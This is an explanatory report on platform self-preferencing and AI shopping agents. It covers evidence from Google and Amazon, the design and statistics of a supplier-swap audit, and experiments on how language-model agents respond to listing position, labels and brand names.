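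Google's best evidence about users is an experiment from late 2024, when it briefly replaced the hotel map and the results beneath it with plain links for users in Germany, Belgium and Estonia. Google reported that people were less satisfied, took longer to find hotels and gave up more often (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Says EU DMA Changes Resulted In Largest Reduction In Search Quality*). It also reported that hotels lost more than 10% of their traffic, while traffic to intermediary sites stayed roughly flat. If those results are right, the change hurt users and hotels without doing much for the intermediary sites that compete with Google.

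But Google tested a different page from the one it launched in 2026. The test removed a useful feature, whereas the new page also gives a prominent place to rival services, which can offer their own maps and prices. The test was also too short to show whether people would get used to the change or start going straight to other sites.

Google's critics disagree about what is wrong with its proposals. Foo's *Rivals criticise Google's search result changes, call for EU antitrust charges* reported that more than 20 comparison sites said in December 2024 that an earlier version still broke the rules. That version offered comparison sites new advertising slots as well as free ones. The *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), published on the day of the decision, warned instead that Google's solutions would favour intermediaries over businesses that sell directly. The European Commission had called the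 changes Google was testing "substantial progress", according to Law Society Gazette's *Google fined €890 million for DMA breaches* (2026).

An independent study could compare how much travellers inside and outside the EU pay and how long they take to book. It would have to exclude the first days, because Mehta (2026), in *Google Search is being forced to change*, found that some flight and hotel searches still showed Google's own services at the top on launch day. Even then, the study would measure only the effect of the particular page Google designed, so a poor result could mean either that equal treatment hurts users or that Google complied clumsily.

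### How high Amazon ranks its own brands

Researchers have had better access to Amazon because they can record what shoppers see there. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) asked 184 frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States to install a browser extension that recorded their searches. It recorded 3,019 searches, with about 228,000 results, in the summer and autumn of 2022. Within a search, Amazon's own brands appeared about six places higher than other products. Low prices and good ratings explained much of that gap, but about four places remained after the researchers accounted for everything they could see on the page. Paying for a sponsored place moved a product up six to seven places.

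Other studies got very different numbers. *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* used more than 8 million search results from 22 of Amazon's national sites and found an advantage of 24 places after controlling for only a few basic product characteristics. The gap shrank after the EU designated Amazon a gatekeeper. Jürgensmeier and Skiera compared Amazon Basics with other sellers' private-label products and found almost no favouritism after controlling for attributes that may legitimately affect a ranking. The studies also differ in their samples, but the spread in their results suggests that the estimated advantage depends heavily on what the researcher controls for.

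None of these gaps shows that buyers were worse off. Reimers and Waldfogel propose calling a ranking biased if another ranking would produce a larger weighted total of benefits to buyers and sellers, using whatever weights the platform is supposed to give each group. Suppose one ranking gives buyers £100 of benefit and sellers £50, and another gives buyers £90 and sellers £50. The second is biased, because switching to the first would help buyers without hurting sellers. A third ranking that gives buyers £90 and sellers £65 might just reflect a greater weight on sellers. Under this definition, an operator can put its own goods first without bias if buyers like them enough.

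### Hiding Amazon's brands from shoppers

In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), the same team that measured Amazon's rankings, later tested how Amazon's own brands affect buyers. They recruited shoppers between June and October 2023 and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group saw Amazon as usual. The browser extension hid Amazon's brands from the second group and the same number of random products from the third. The researchers asked 1,579 people to choose products such as batteries, socks and paper towels. To make the choices realistic, they bought one of the chosen products for a third of the people who finished the task.

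Hiding Amazon's brands changed little for shoppers. They chose products with similar prices and star ratings but fewer reviews, about 19,000 on average instead of 28,000. They didn't search for longer or visit other shops more, and they rated the products they received about as highly. This is the study's most direct evidence, and it suggests that most buyers could do without Amazon's brands.

The researchers then used the choices to estimate how much shoppers valued each product, and simulated different rules. They measured the effect in consumer surplus, which is the difference between what a product is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays:

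| Simulated change | Effect on consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Remove Amazon's brands | Falls by 5.4%, or $0.17 per search |
| Remove the same number of random products | Falls by 3.0% |
| Move Amazon's brands down six places | Falls by 0.3% |

Amazon ranked its own brands about six places above products that looked similar, and hidden quality explained only about one of those places. By this measure Amazon favoured itself, but correcting the favouritism made buyers slightly worse off. Farronato and colleagues explain that some shoppers particularly like Amazon's brands and benefit from seeing them near the top.

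Both opponents and supporters of neutrality rules can cite this result. The baseline surplus was $3.23 per search, so a fall of 0.3% is worth about one cent. A rule that cost buyers a cent per search would be easy to justify if it substantially improved competition. The larger loss of 17 cents matters if an operator withdraws its own products, either in response to a rule or because a regulator orders it to.

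These welfare figures depend on how strongly shoppers respond to price, which the researchers had no good way to measure, so they set that value to match sellers' reported profit margins. They also left out longer-term effects, such as new sellers entering once Amazon's brands are less prominent. Fradkin was an Amazon employee by August 2025, although according to the paper, the team had already completed the research.

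The simulated demotion was also crude because it moved Amazon's brands down for everybody. An agent with data on each user's preferences could keep recommending those brands to people who like them and stop favouring them for everyone else, which might eliminate the one-cent loss. Haupt's non-preferencing allows recommendations to be personalised in this way, but identity-blindness doesn't.

### Two sellers of the same product

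The closest parallel to kettles A and B is Amazon's Buy Box, because the sellers competing for it all offer the same product. *Entry Into Two-Sided Markets Shaped By Platform-Guided Search* (Lee and Musolff, 2023) uses data on 50,486 products from a company that adjusts prices on sellers' behalf. The data cover August 2018 to March 2020 and show which offer Amazon recommended and, for one seller of each product, every sale.

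Amazon favoured its own offers by the equivalent of a 6% discount. On a £30 kettle, that would let the operator's shop charge about £1.90 more than B and still have an equal chance of the recommendation. But buyers also preferred buying from Amazon, and Lee and Musolff estimate that the favouritism left buyers slightly better off, by $9 per product per month. In their model, it had little effect on other sellers' prices or on how many sellers entered the market.

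That gain assumes that Amazon keeps its prices the same. If Amazon raised them by more than 2%, or 60p on a £30 kettle, buyers could be worse off. An advantage worth 6% seems large enough to allow a rise of that size. A regulator should therefore watch the operator's prices as well as its rankings, because favouritism can become harmful even if the algorithm doesn't change.

Favouritism also had a small effect compared with having recommendations at all. Lee and Musolff estimate that Amazon's recommendations are worth $30 billion to buyers even if prices stay fixed, while the favouritism costs them $0.7 billion. A seller that cuts its price by 1% becomes roughly 20% more likely to win the Buy Box, so sellers compete hard on price. A neutrality rule that weakened this incentive to cut prices could cost buyers far more than the favouritism does. Guaranteeing shops A and B each a share of sales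 weakens the incentive, but tossing a coin between them only when their prices match keeps it, because either shop can win every sale by charging a penny less.

Just 34% of Amazon's buyers considered only the recommended offer. When an agent makes the purchase itself, that share is effectively 100%, so the same bias would shift many more sales, and it would matter more whether the favoured shop deserved them.

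Etro (2023), in *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing*, surveys the theory and concludes that the conditions for self-preferencing to cause harm are rarely met. A marketplace that steers a buyer to its own product gives up the commission it would have earned on a rival's sale. It therefore normally gains only if its own product sells better or costs less to supply, and buyers tend to benefit in both cases.

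This protection depends on the fee the operator gives up by steering buyers away from another supplier. In an invented example, an agent's operator earns £6 when a buyer chooses supplier A and £3 when the buyer chooses supplier B. If all 100 buyers would accept B, sending them to A instead earns the operator more only if more than half of them still buy. If the operator earns nothing on B, it gains from pushing A as long as anyone accepts. Compared with a marketplace that charges every seller, an operator funded by subscriptions may therefore have a stronger reason to favour a shop it owns, although it also risks losing subscribers.

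### When an accurate shortlist backfires

An agent that favours no supplier can still leave a buyer worse off. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a market with three products of high, middle and low quality. A platform sells two of them, and buyers don't come across the third until the platform introduces an AI. The AI acts either as an assistant, which shows each buyer the two best products for them, or as an agent, which picks the best one. It selects products using each buyer's exact preferences and ignores the platform's revenue.

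The trouble arises because buyers in the model give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out. Price stands out if the two prices differ proportionally more than the two qualities do, and buyers then give quality only part of its true weight.

Suppose a shop sells a premium kettle and a basic one, and that when price stands out, a certain buyer gives quality 60% of its true weight. An assistant arrives and finds a mid-range kettle elsewhere. The new competition brings the premium kettle's price down from £40 to £36. The numbers here are invented to show the mechanism:

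| Pair the buyer sees | Kettle | True worth | Price | True benefit | Benefit as it seems to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | Premium | £100 | £40 | £60 | £20 |
| | Basic | £30 | £8 | £22 | £10 |
| With the assistant | Premium | £100 | £36 | £64 | £24 |
| | Mid-range | £80 | £22 | £58 | £26 |

Before the assistant, the buyer chose the premium kettle and got £60 of benefit. With the assistant, the same kettle is £4 cheaper and still the best choice, and the assistant ranks it first. But when the buyer sees it next to the mid-range kettle, the extra quality no longer seems worth the extra £14. The buyer switches to the mid-range kettle and gets £58 of benefit, £2 less than before.

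Guo and colleagues call this the "alignment paradox". It affects only some buyers. In their model, buyers as a group still gain when the platform's own two products are the best and the worst. The model assumes that the assistant always shows exactly two products and knows each buyer's tastes perfectly. Nobody has yet shown how often real assistants cause such switches.

The example also shows a conflict between buyers and suppliers. The assistant could help this buyer by showing the premium kettle next to the basic one, since the buyer would then choose the premium kettle and get £64 of benefit. But it would have to leave out the mid-range kettle, which is second-best, in favour of the basic one, which is worst, and the mid-range kettle's seller would have good reason to call that unfair. An auditor who checked only whether the assistant ranked the kettles correctly would miss both the buyer's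 loss and the reason for leaving the mid-range kettle out.

An agent that picks the kettle itself avoids the bad comparison, and at any given prices its choice is at least as good for the buyer as the one the buyer would have made. But sellers may respond by changing their prices. Shoppers who underrate quality are reluctant to pay for it, which keeps prices down. An agent that gives quality its full value removes that pressure.

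Suppose the three kettles in the model have quality scores of 100, 90 and 50, and the platform sells the top two. If unaided shoppers give quality 60% of its true weight, introducing an agent raises the price of the best kettle by 63% and the price of the second-best by 49%. If shoppers already give quality its full weight, those prices fall by 2% and 11%, because the agent also brings in the cheap kettle as a competitor. So in this model, whether an impartial agent helps buyers depends heavily on how badly they were choosing without it.

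### Measuring the effect on an agent's buyers

The studies of Google and Amazon all concern pages that a person reads, and the Guo model is not based on data. To find out how a neutrality rule affects an agent's buyers, someone would have to compare the operator's usual agent with a version that follows the rule, most simply by assigning buyers to them at random. The experiment would need more than one neutral version, because an identity-blind agent and a non-preferencing one could have quite different effects.

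The experiment should measure what buyers pay in total, how often they return things and how satisfied they are some weeks later, rather than clicks or completed purchases. It would need about 8,200 purchases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 returns per thousand. A large operator could collect those in a day. Results for different types of buyer would take longer, but they matter because an average can hide a group that particularly likes the operator's brand.

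An experiment that applies the rule to a random group of buyers would miss changes in prices. A shop usually charges everyone the same price, so buyers in both groups would face the same prices even if the rule made sellers compete harder. To capture that effect, the operator would have to apply the rule to whole product categories chosen at random, such as kettles or lamps, and leave it in place long enough for sellers to adjust. The number of categories would then limit the experiment's precision, so it might need hundreds of them.

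Effects on entry would take even longer to observe. If favouritism drives out independent shops, buyers may not notice until few are left, and an eight-week study will measure only the convenience of the operator's own shop. Researchers could follow the same categories for a year or two, count how many sellers join and leave, and track the operator's prices afterwards.

Someone other than the operator should choose in advance which outcomes to measure, and should hold the data. The operator should also have to agree the design of the neutral version with outsiders, because the operator has a reason to make that version worse than necessary. For example, if the neutral agent also lacks the operator's one-tap checkout, buyers will probably prefer the biased one, and the result will be weak evidence about the effect of neutrality.

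## How a supplier-swap test works

An operator can refuse to experiment on its own buyers, so outsiders need a test that works without its help. Some have compared one company's rankings with another's, but a 2011 dispute about Google shows why such comparisons are rarely conclusive.

### Google against Bing

In August 2010, Benjamin Edelman of Harvard and Benjamin Lockwood ran 32 searches, such as "email" and "maps", on five search engines. A Google service came first in 11 of the searches on Google, 5 on Bing and 3 on Yahoo. Edelman and Lockwood thought the simplest explanation was that Google favoured its own services. Click data gave this some support, since Google listed Gmail first and Yahoo Mail second for "email", yet Gmail got 29% of the clicks and Yahoo Mail got 54%.

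The main reply came from Joshua Wright, a professor of law and economics, in *Investigating Search Bias* (2011). He argued that search engines use different algorithms on purpose, and that people who choose Google probably like Google's services, so two engines' results would differ even if neither was biased. He also objected that Edelman and Lockwood had picked searches likely to bring up Google's services, and that bias alone wouldn't prove harm to users. His reply to the Gmail example was weaker. He said Yahoo Mail's clicks showed that Google hadn't shut it out, which matters in competition law but doesn't explain why Google listed the less popular service first.

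*Extending & Rebutting Edelman & Lockwood on Search Bias* (Wright, 2011) repeated the 32 searches and added Blekko, an engine independent of Google and Microsoft, as a control. In 7 of the 32 searches, Google put its own service first when neither other engine did, and Bing did the same with Microsoft's in 5. Across the whole first page, Bing's figure was higher, at 13.2% against Google's 7.9%. (Wright calls these shares of the searches, but 7.9% of 32 isn't a whole number, so they are probably shares of the results.) *How Much Search Bias Is There?* (Wright, 2011) used a random sample of 1,000 searches and found that Google put its own content first when no other engine did 6.7% of the time, and Bing 14.3%. Which engine looked more biased therefore depended on which searches the researcher chose and how much of the page they counted.

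Even a perfect count couldn't have shown whether an engine was biased or just judged relevance differently. Both sides also had corporate ties that made their work easy to dismiss. Google called Edelman a paid consultant to Microsoft, according to KUNC's *Researchers* (2011). In *my new empirical study on defining and measuring search bias*, Wright (2011) disclosed that Google supported ICLE, which published the study, but said Google was not involved in the work.

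Researchers studying Amazon later ran into the same problem. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) reports that Amazon's own offers won most contests for the Buy Box, but the researchers couldn't tell from the data whether Amazon favoured its own offers or buyers preferred them.

Another of Edelman's comparisons was more promising. Edelman and Lockwood explain in Appendix 1 of their study that adding a punctuation mark to the end of a Google search normally changed nothing, but for certain searches it made Google's own links disappear from the top. Because both searches ran on the same engine, the change couldn't be explained as a difference of opinion between two companies. The supplier-swap test uses the same logic, but changes the supplier instead of the punctuation.

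### Exchanging the names

A supplier-swap test exchanges supplier identities between otherwise identical offers and measures the change in the agent's choices. It has five steps:

1. Write two listings with the same price, delivery, rating and specification.
2. Put the first shop's name on listing 1 and the second shop's name on listing 2. In the other half of the sessions, exchange the names and nothing else. These two halves are the "arms" of the test.
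3. Within each arm, show each listing first in half of the sessions.
4. Start every session afresh, with the same request, and run the arms in a random order.
5. Count how often the agent picks listing 1 under each name.

The wording of the two listings can differ slightly, because each listing appears under each supplier's name equally often and any advantage in the wording cancels out. The main benefit of the method is that an auditor who writes both listings doesn't need a list of every legitimate reason to rank one product above another. Jürgensmeier and Skiera needed such a list for their test for self-preferencing on Amazon. They built it from what they could observe, Amazon's own disclosures and a consumer survey, and they could still have missed something.

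*Source Preference in the Wild* used this design on 12 models. It presented each pair of items in both orders, with the original sources and with the sources exchanged, which makes four sessions per pair. An auditor should exchange web addresses along with names, because when the researchers hid all the clues to an item's source, restoring the address alone brought back most of the effect.

When the agent sees a whole page of offers, the auditor has to account for every position on it, not just first and second. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, where different models preferred different columns. The auditor can assign places at random, as this study did, or rotate the list so that every offer appears once in every place.

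The fourth step guards against differences between sessions that are unrelated to the shops. If the auditor ran one arm on Monday and the other on Tuesday, an overnight update to the model could look like favouritism. The agent's memory of its user also matters. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, found that a stored note about a favourite publisher raised that publisher's presence among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. Hagar's free software for auditing agents starts each session in an empty workspace, can fix the memory and search results in advance, and logs everything sent to the model.

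A third arm without shop names can show whether one name attracts the agent or the other repels it. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) used a similar design for persuasive messages, with separate conditions that promoted the first product, the second product or neither.

### The test on kettles A and B

A and B suit the test well, because they are the same kettle at £30 with the same delivery. Let p₁ be the share of sessions in which the agent picks listing 1 when it carries A's name, and p₀ the share when it carries B's name. With n sessions in each arm, the estimated effect of the name is

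D = p₁ − p₀

and its standard error, which measures how much D would vary by chance if someone repeated the test, is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n]

The 95% confidence interval is D ± 1.96 × SE. Also counting picks of listing 2 would add no information, because the agent picks listing 2 whenever it doesn't pick listing 1.

Suppose an auditor runs 1,600 sessions per arm and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

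| Name on listing 1 | Picked when shown first | Picked when shown second | Picked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's shop | 504 of 800 (63%) | 344 of 800 (43%) | 848 of 1,600 (53%) |
| B's shop | 456 of 800 (57%) | 296 of 800 (37%) | 752 of 1,600 (47%) |

A's name adds six points, with a confidence interval of 2.5 to 9.5 points. The interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Over 1,000 sales, A would get about 530 and B about 470, although the only difference the agent saw between their offers was the shop.

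Being shown first adds 20 points, more than three times as much as A's name adds. An auditor who always put A's listing first would have seen A win 63% of the time and might have blamed the operator for a gap caused mostly by listing order.

The columns also matter when the overall shares are equal. An agent that always picks the first listing passes the test with D at zero. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, warn that a share of one half can hide a strong preference for a position in the list. The auditor should therefore report results for each position.

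### How many sessions it takes

The number of sessions depends mostly on the size of the gap the auditor wants to detect. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (its "power"), the standard formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Distinguishing 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 sessions per arm. Distinguishing 50% from 51% takes about 39,000, because a gap one-fifth the size needs 25 times as many sessions. At an assumed 5p a session, the two arms together would cost about £156 for the first test and £3,900 for the second. A regulator or a big retailer could afford even the larger test, though an operator may limit how many requests an outsider can make.

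These gaps are differences between arms, so each is twice the gain or loss a shop sees relative to an even split. When the agent chooses between two offers, a five-point gap means that A wins 52.5% of the sessions and B wins 47.5%.

The formula assumes that the sessions are independent, which is reasonable for repeated sessions with one pair of kettles. But an auditor usually wants to know about the agent's choices in general, and repeating the kettle test 39,000 times doesn't show how the agent chooses between other products, such as lamps. Suppose the effect of A's name varies between products with a standard deviation of ten points. A test of six products then leaves a standard error of about four points (10/√6) in the average effect, however many sessions the auditor runs. Detecting an average effect of one point would take almost 800 products.

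Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials, but with only six pairs of products in each of two categories. To get a confidence interval that reflects the small number of pairs, they drew six pairs at random from the six, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result. They did this 2,000 times and took the range that covered the middle 95% of the results. They warn that with so few pairs the interval may still be too narrow. An auditor with a fixed budget should generally test more products with fewer sessions each.

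Testing many products separately also raises the risk of a false alarm. If an agent favours no supplier and an auditor runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will wrongly indicate favouritism (1 − 0.95²⁰). The auditor should either set a stricter standard for each test or decide beforehand to judge the average result.

### Showing that a gap is small

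If the test finds no significant difference, the agent may be neutral or the test may have been too small to detect a bias. A test with only 100 sessions per arm would miss a real gap of five points about 89% of the time. An operator that ran such a test could truthfully report that it had found no evidence of favouritism, but the result would be almost no evidence that the agent is neutral.

An operator with little data can easily satisfy part of Haupt's proposed protocol. Haupt starts from the hypothesis that the platform doesn't favour itself, and asks the operator to report that a test couldn't reject the hypothesis that its rankings follow the declared policy. *Source Preference in the Wild* is more careful. It labels some sources "neutral", but explains that this means there is too little evidence of a preference, not that the preference is zero.

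An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first picks a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and the agent passes only if the data rule out anything larger. To check this, the auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for D, all of which must lie within the margin. This is the same as running two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a gap beyond the margin in A's favour and one to rule out such a gap in B's. An agent whose true gap is as large as the margin will pass at most about 5% of the time.

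If the true gap is zero and the margin is m, the number of sessions per arm for an 80% chance of passing is

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.5 / m²

Testing for a margin of two points takes about 10,700 sessions per arm. The interval then extends 1.1 points either side of D, so the agent passes if D is within about 0.9 points of zero. With only 100 sessions per arm, the interval would extend almost 12 points either side and no agent could pass. An operator that wants to pass therefore has a reason to run a large test.

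| Aim of the test | Sessions per arm |
|---|---|
| Detect a gap of 5 points | 1,560 |
| Detect a gap of 1 point | 39,000 |
| Show that the gap is under 5 points, if it is really zero | 1,700 |
| Show that the gap is under 2 points, if it is really zero | 10,700 |
| Show that the gap is under 2 points, if it is really 1 point | 31,000 |
| Show that the gap is under 1 point, if it is really zero | 43,000 |

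The margin is a judgement about how much favouritism to tolerate, and it can't be derived statistically. Over a million sales, even a two-point margin would let A take 510,000 and leave B with 490,000. The auditor should also fix the margin before seeing any results, because afterwards they could always choose one that the agent would have met.

An agent that treats suppliers exactly equally can still fail the test by chance. If it must pass in all 20 product categories and has an 80% chance in each, it will succeed only about 1% of the time. Raising the chance in each category to 99% takes about 22,300 sessions per arm, and the agent would then pass all 20 about 82% of the time.

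### What a name is worth in money

A gap of six percentage points is hard to compare with other things a buyer cares about. Buecheler and colleagues propose expressing an influence on the agent as a price. They show a model two matched products, add a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of them, and raise that product's price in steps from 0% to 26% above the other's. The sentence's "price-equivalent" is the premium at which the model picks the product half the time. As in a swap test, they balance the product order and alternate which product gets the sentence.

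Buecheler and colleagues mainly tested sentences that sellers can add to a listing, but the method should work equally well for a shop's name. Suppose two agents both pick A 53% of the time when the prices are equal (the numbers are again invented):

| A's price, with B at £30 | First agent picks A | Second agent picks A |
|---|---|---|
| £30.00 | 53% | 53% |
| £30.60 (2% more) | 41% | 52% |
| £31.20 (4% more) | 28% | 51% |
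| £31.80 (6% more) | 17% | 50% |

For the first agent, A's share falls to half at about £30.15, a quarter of the way from £30.00 to £30.60, so A's name is worth about 15p. For the second agent, A's name is worth £1.80. An ordinary swap test would give the two agents the same score, but with the second, A's owner could charge 6% more than B and still make half the sales.

The method is most useful when an influence is strong, because the choice rate can't rise further once a name or sentence wins every session at equal prices. In one of Buecheler and colleagues' tests, a remark about a printed serial number and a claim to be the best-selling model both won nearly every time, but the first was worth a premium of 2% and the second 13%.

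An agent can have a high price-equivalent because it gives little weight to price, rather than because it strongly favours the name. This may be true of the second agent in the table. Buecheler and colleagues therefore also run a control in which the two products are identical, neither has an added sentence and one costs more. If the agent often picks the more expensive one, its price-equivalents will be inflated. The buyer loses money whether the agent favours a name or ignores prices, but the remedy is different, because an agent that ignores prices needs fixing whichever shop it prefers.

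The figures are also less exact than they look. The best-seller claim was worth 13% overall, but between 10% and more than 26% for individual pairs of headphones. Rewording the request moved some results by about eight points. Buecheler and colleagues trust the ranking of influences and rough bands, but not exact percentages. When the agent still prefers the product at the highest price tested, the auditor can report only a minimum for the effect. When the agent avoids the product even at equal prices, the auditor would have to cut the product's price to measure it.

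### Pairs that a model finds implausible

Swapping the shops on A and B produces two believable listings when many shops sell the same kettle. But if A's shop belongs to the operator and sells the kettle under its own brand, a listing for that kettle from B's shop describes an offer that doesn't exist. A model that recognises the brand may avoid the listing because it looks like a mistake or a fake, and the auditor would record this as favouritism towards A's shop.

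Invented names cause a similar problem. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) offered models one real brand and nine fictional ones with identical specifications, and the models chose the real brand in every valid trial. Either a preference for the real brand or a bias against unfamiliar names could explain this. The paper argues for the first explanation because the models readily switched once a fictional brand had a small advantage. That rules out a strong bias against unfamiliar names, but a mild one would look much the same as a mild preference for a known name.

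An auditor can reduce the problem by using only real shops that could plausibly sell the product, and by also swapping the names of independent shops. If A's name beats B's by six points, and so does the name of a third shop with no tie to the operator, ownership probably isn't the reason.

A more basic difficulty is that outsiders can't swap supplier names in a real shop, so they have to build a mock shop or give the agent prepared search results. This tests how the model responds to a name on the page, but not what the operator's own systems do. For example, the operator might mark its own offers in the catalogue with a hidden code that the ranking program uses. An outsider's swap would leave that code unchanged, and only the operator or an auditor with access to its systems could swap it.

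### Favouritism before the final choice

The simplest swap test gives the agent two offers and asks it to pick one, so it can't detect favouritism at earlier stages. Suppose A's listing reaches the candidate set in 90% of sessions and B's in only 70%, independently of each other, and the agent chooses evenly between them when both are present. Over 1,000 requests, it sees both offers 630 times and gives each supplier 315 sales. It sees only A 270 times and only B 70 times. A ends up with 585 sales and B with 385, even though a swap test at the final stage would show no gap.

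Agents often stop looking early, which *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of shopping agents, calls "premature search closure". In its hardest shopping tasks, all 50 of one model's failed attempts ended on the first of 88 pages, with an acceptable product but not the best one. An operator that placed its own offers on the first page would win those sales even if the agent chose without bias among the offers it saw.

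The auditor should swap the suppliers' names throughout the mock shop before the search starts, then let the agent complete the purchase, recording which offers appear in the results, which ones the agent opens and which one it buys. Wadi and Ma (2026) separated inspection from choice in this way over 7,000 sessions, and found that listings in the middle of a page were the least likely to be inspected. Full runs are slower, and each may take dozens of steps, so an auditor might test only the final choice on many products and do full runs on a few.

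The agent's questions to the buyer are harder to test. When two offers are identical apart from the shop, no question about price or returns can favour either, so the auditor needs offers that differ, such as A and C. The auditor would then switch which shop the operator owns and check whether the questions change. If the agent asks about returns when the operator owns A's shop and about price when the operator owns C's, the agent is steering the buyer towards the operator's offer each time.

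### When a name is allowed to matter

A swap test measures whether an agent is identity-blind, so a gap doesn't prove that the agent has breached non-preferencing, and the size of the gap is a poor guide to whether it has. An agent that sends every buyer to A because A is the better shop would show a gap of 100 points without breaking that rule. An agent with a gap of only three points would break it if the two shops were equally good and the agent favored one because the operator earned a higher margin on its sales.

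A second swap can narrow the explanation. The auditor leaves the shops' names in place and changes only the record of which shop the operator owns. A's reputation stays with A, so if the agent's choices follow the change of ownership, the quality of A's service can't be the reason. Buyers might conceivably trust a shop more because the operator owns it, but the operator would need evidence of that.

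An operator could pass the ownership swap and still favour itself, for example by writing A's name into its ranking program. An auditor who can run the name swap on the operator's own systems would find that the name affects the ranking. The operator could then reply that A is the better shop, and checking that would again require randomly assigning real buyers to the two shops.

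## What experiments have found in current shopping agents

Researchers have run many thousands of trials in which models choose products in mock shops. These trials show a lot about how position, labels, sellers' claims and brand names affect an agent's choices, but very little about how ownership does. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Eight products on a page

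Allouah and colleagues, a team from Columbia, Yale and the company MyCustomAI, stocked their mock shop with eight kinds of product, such as staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. Each page showed eight real Amazon listings of one kind, in two rows of four. The agent received a screenshot and a request to pick something good for a typical person, then put one product in the basket. The researchers made 500 versions of each page, in which they shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels such as "Sponsored" at random. Because of this randomization, differences in product quality can't explain the effects of position or labels.

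The October 2025 version of the study by Allouah and colleagues covers Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A later version covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Their poster for the later version reports effects in the same directions, so the general pattern seems to have persisted in the newer models. The detailed 2025 estimates are for the older three models.

If all eight products were identical, an agent with no position bias would choose each place 12.5% of the time. The 2025 estimates imply these shares instead:

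| Model | Most favoured place | Least favoured place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column (27%) | Bottom row, first column (3%) |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column (37%) | Bottom row, third column (4%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column (20%) | Bottom row, second column (6%) |

A product in the top left corner would get 37% of GPT-4.1's purchases but 11% of Claude's. A shop therefore can't offer sellers one place that works best for every agent.

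The models still favoured certain positions when they received a ranked text list, like one a commerce protocol might supply, instead of screenshots. Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product, and Gemini favoured the third. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference to Claude or GPT-4.1, and only weakened Gemini's preference for the top row. An operator could shuffle the list before each purchase, which would spread the advantage among sellers over time, but each buyer's choice would still depend partly on luck.

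### Labels and small differences

Labels also changed the models' choices. The table shows what happens to a product that a model would otherwise pick 10% of the time. The two entries for moving a product to the top row are calculated from the study's estimates.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" label | 24% | 20% | 43% |
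| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Move to the top row and add a "Sponsored" label | 25% | 20% | 11% |

All three models were less likely to choose a product when it was labelled as sponsored. But sellers usually pay for adverts to get a better position, and with Claude and GPT-4.1 the better position raised a product's chance of being chosen far more than the label lowered it. An agent can therefore penalise sponsored labels and still send more buyers to the sellers who pay for adverts.

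The shop's endorsement label, "Overall Pick", let a seller charge between 65% and 138% more, depending on the model, without losing sales. The researchers assigned the label at random, but a real shop could give it mainly to its own goods. An agent that relied on the label would then favour the shop's products, even if the agent's operator had no tie to the shop. When the researchers told the models to prioritise price, the label affected their choices much less, so a clear instruction from the buyer offers some protection.

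The models sometimes missed small differences that should have decided the purchase. In one test, eight products were identical except that one cost 1% less. GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheaper one 9% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 less than 1% of the time. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, failed 64% of the time. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 picked a different one 29% of the time, GPT-4.1 did so 15% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. The reasons the models gave included that the better price or rating was a display error and that the standard price was the safer choice.

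These mistakes give kettle shops A and B less reason to undercut each other, because an agent may overlook a 1% discount (30p on a £30 kettle).

### Which products win, and for how long

To estimate market shares, Allouah and colleagues ran each model 1,000 times per category and shuffled only the order of the listings. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of its fitness watch purchases, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands, including Amazon Basics, never made a sale. Columbia Business School, summarizing the research, describes each model as effectively creating its own miniature market.

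Concentration doesn't prove bias, because the products differed and every simulated buyer made the same vague request. A good agent might reasonably have chosen the same watch for all of them, whereas real buyers would have wanted different things. The disagreement between models is more worrying for sellers, because it means some sales depend on which agent the buyer happens to use.

Updating a single model can also shift sales between products. Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release during the study, so the researchers reran the test on the same products. The most popular office lamp changed from TORCHSTAR to SUNMORY, and the most popular toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The Fitbit Versa lost 25 percentage points of market share, and a Kenmore product lost 26. The preview had slightly favored the bottom row of the page, while the official release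 clearly favored the top.

When the researchers repeated their August experiments in late September, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had not changed significantly, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row had grown.

### Rewriting a listing

Sellers can adapt to the models too. For each category, Allouah and colleagues picked one seller at random and had GPT-4.1 improve its product title. They gave GPT-4.1 the page, the product's features and every rival's sales, and told it not to invent anything. The new title raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the shopping agent, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

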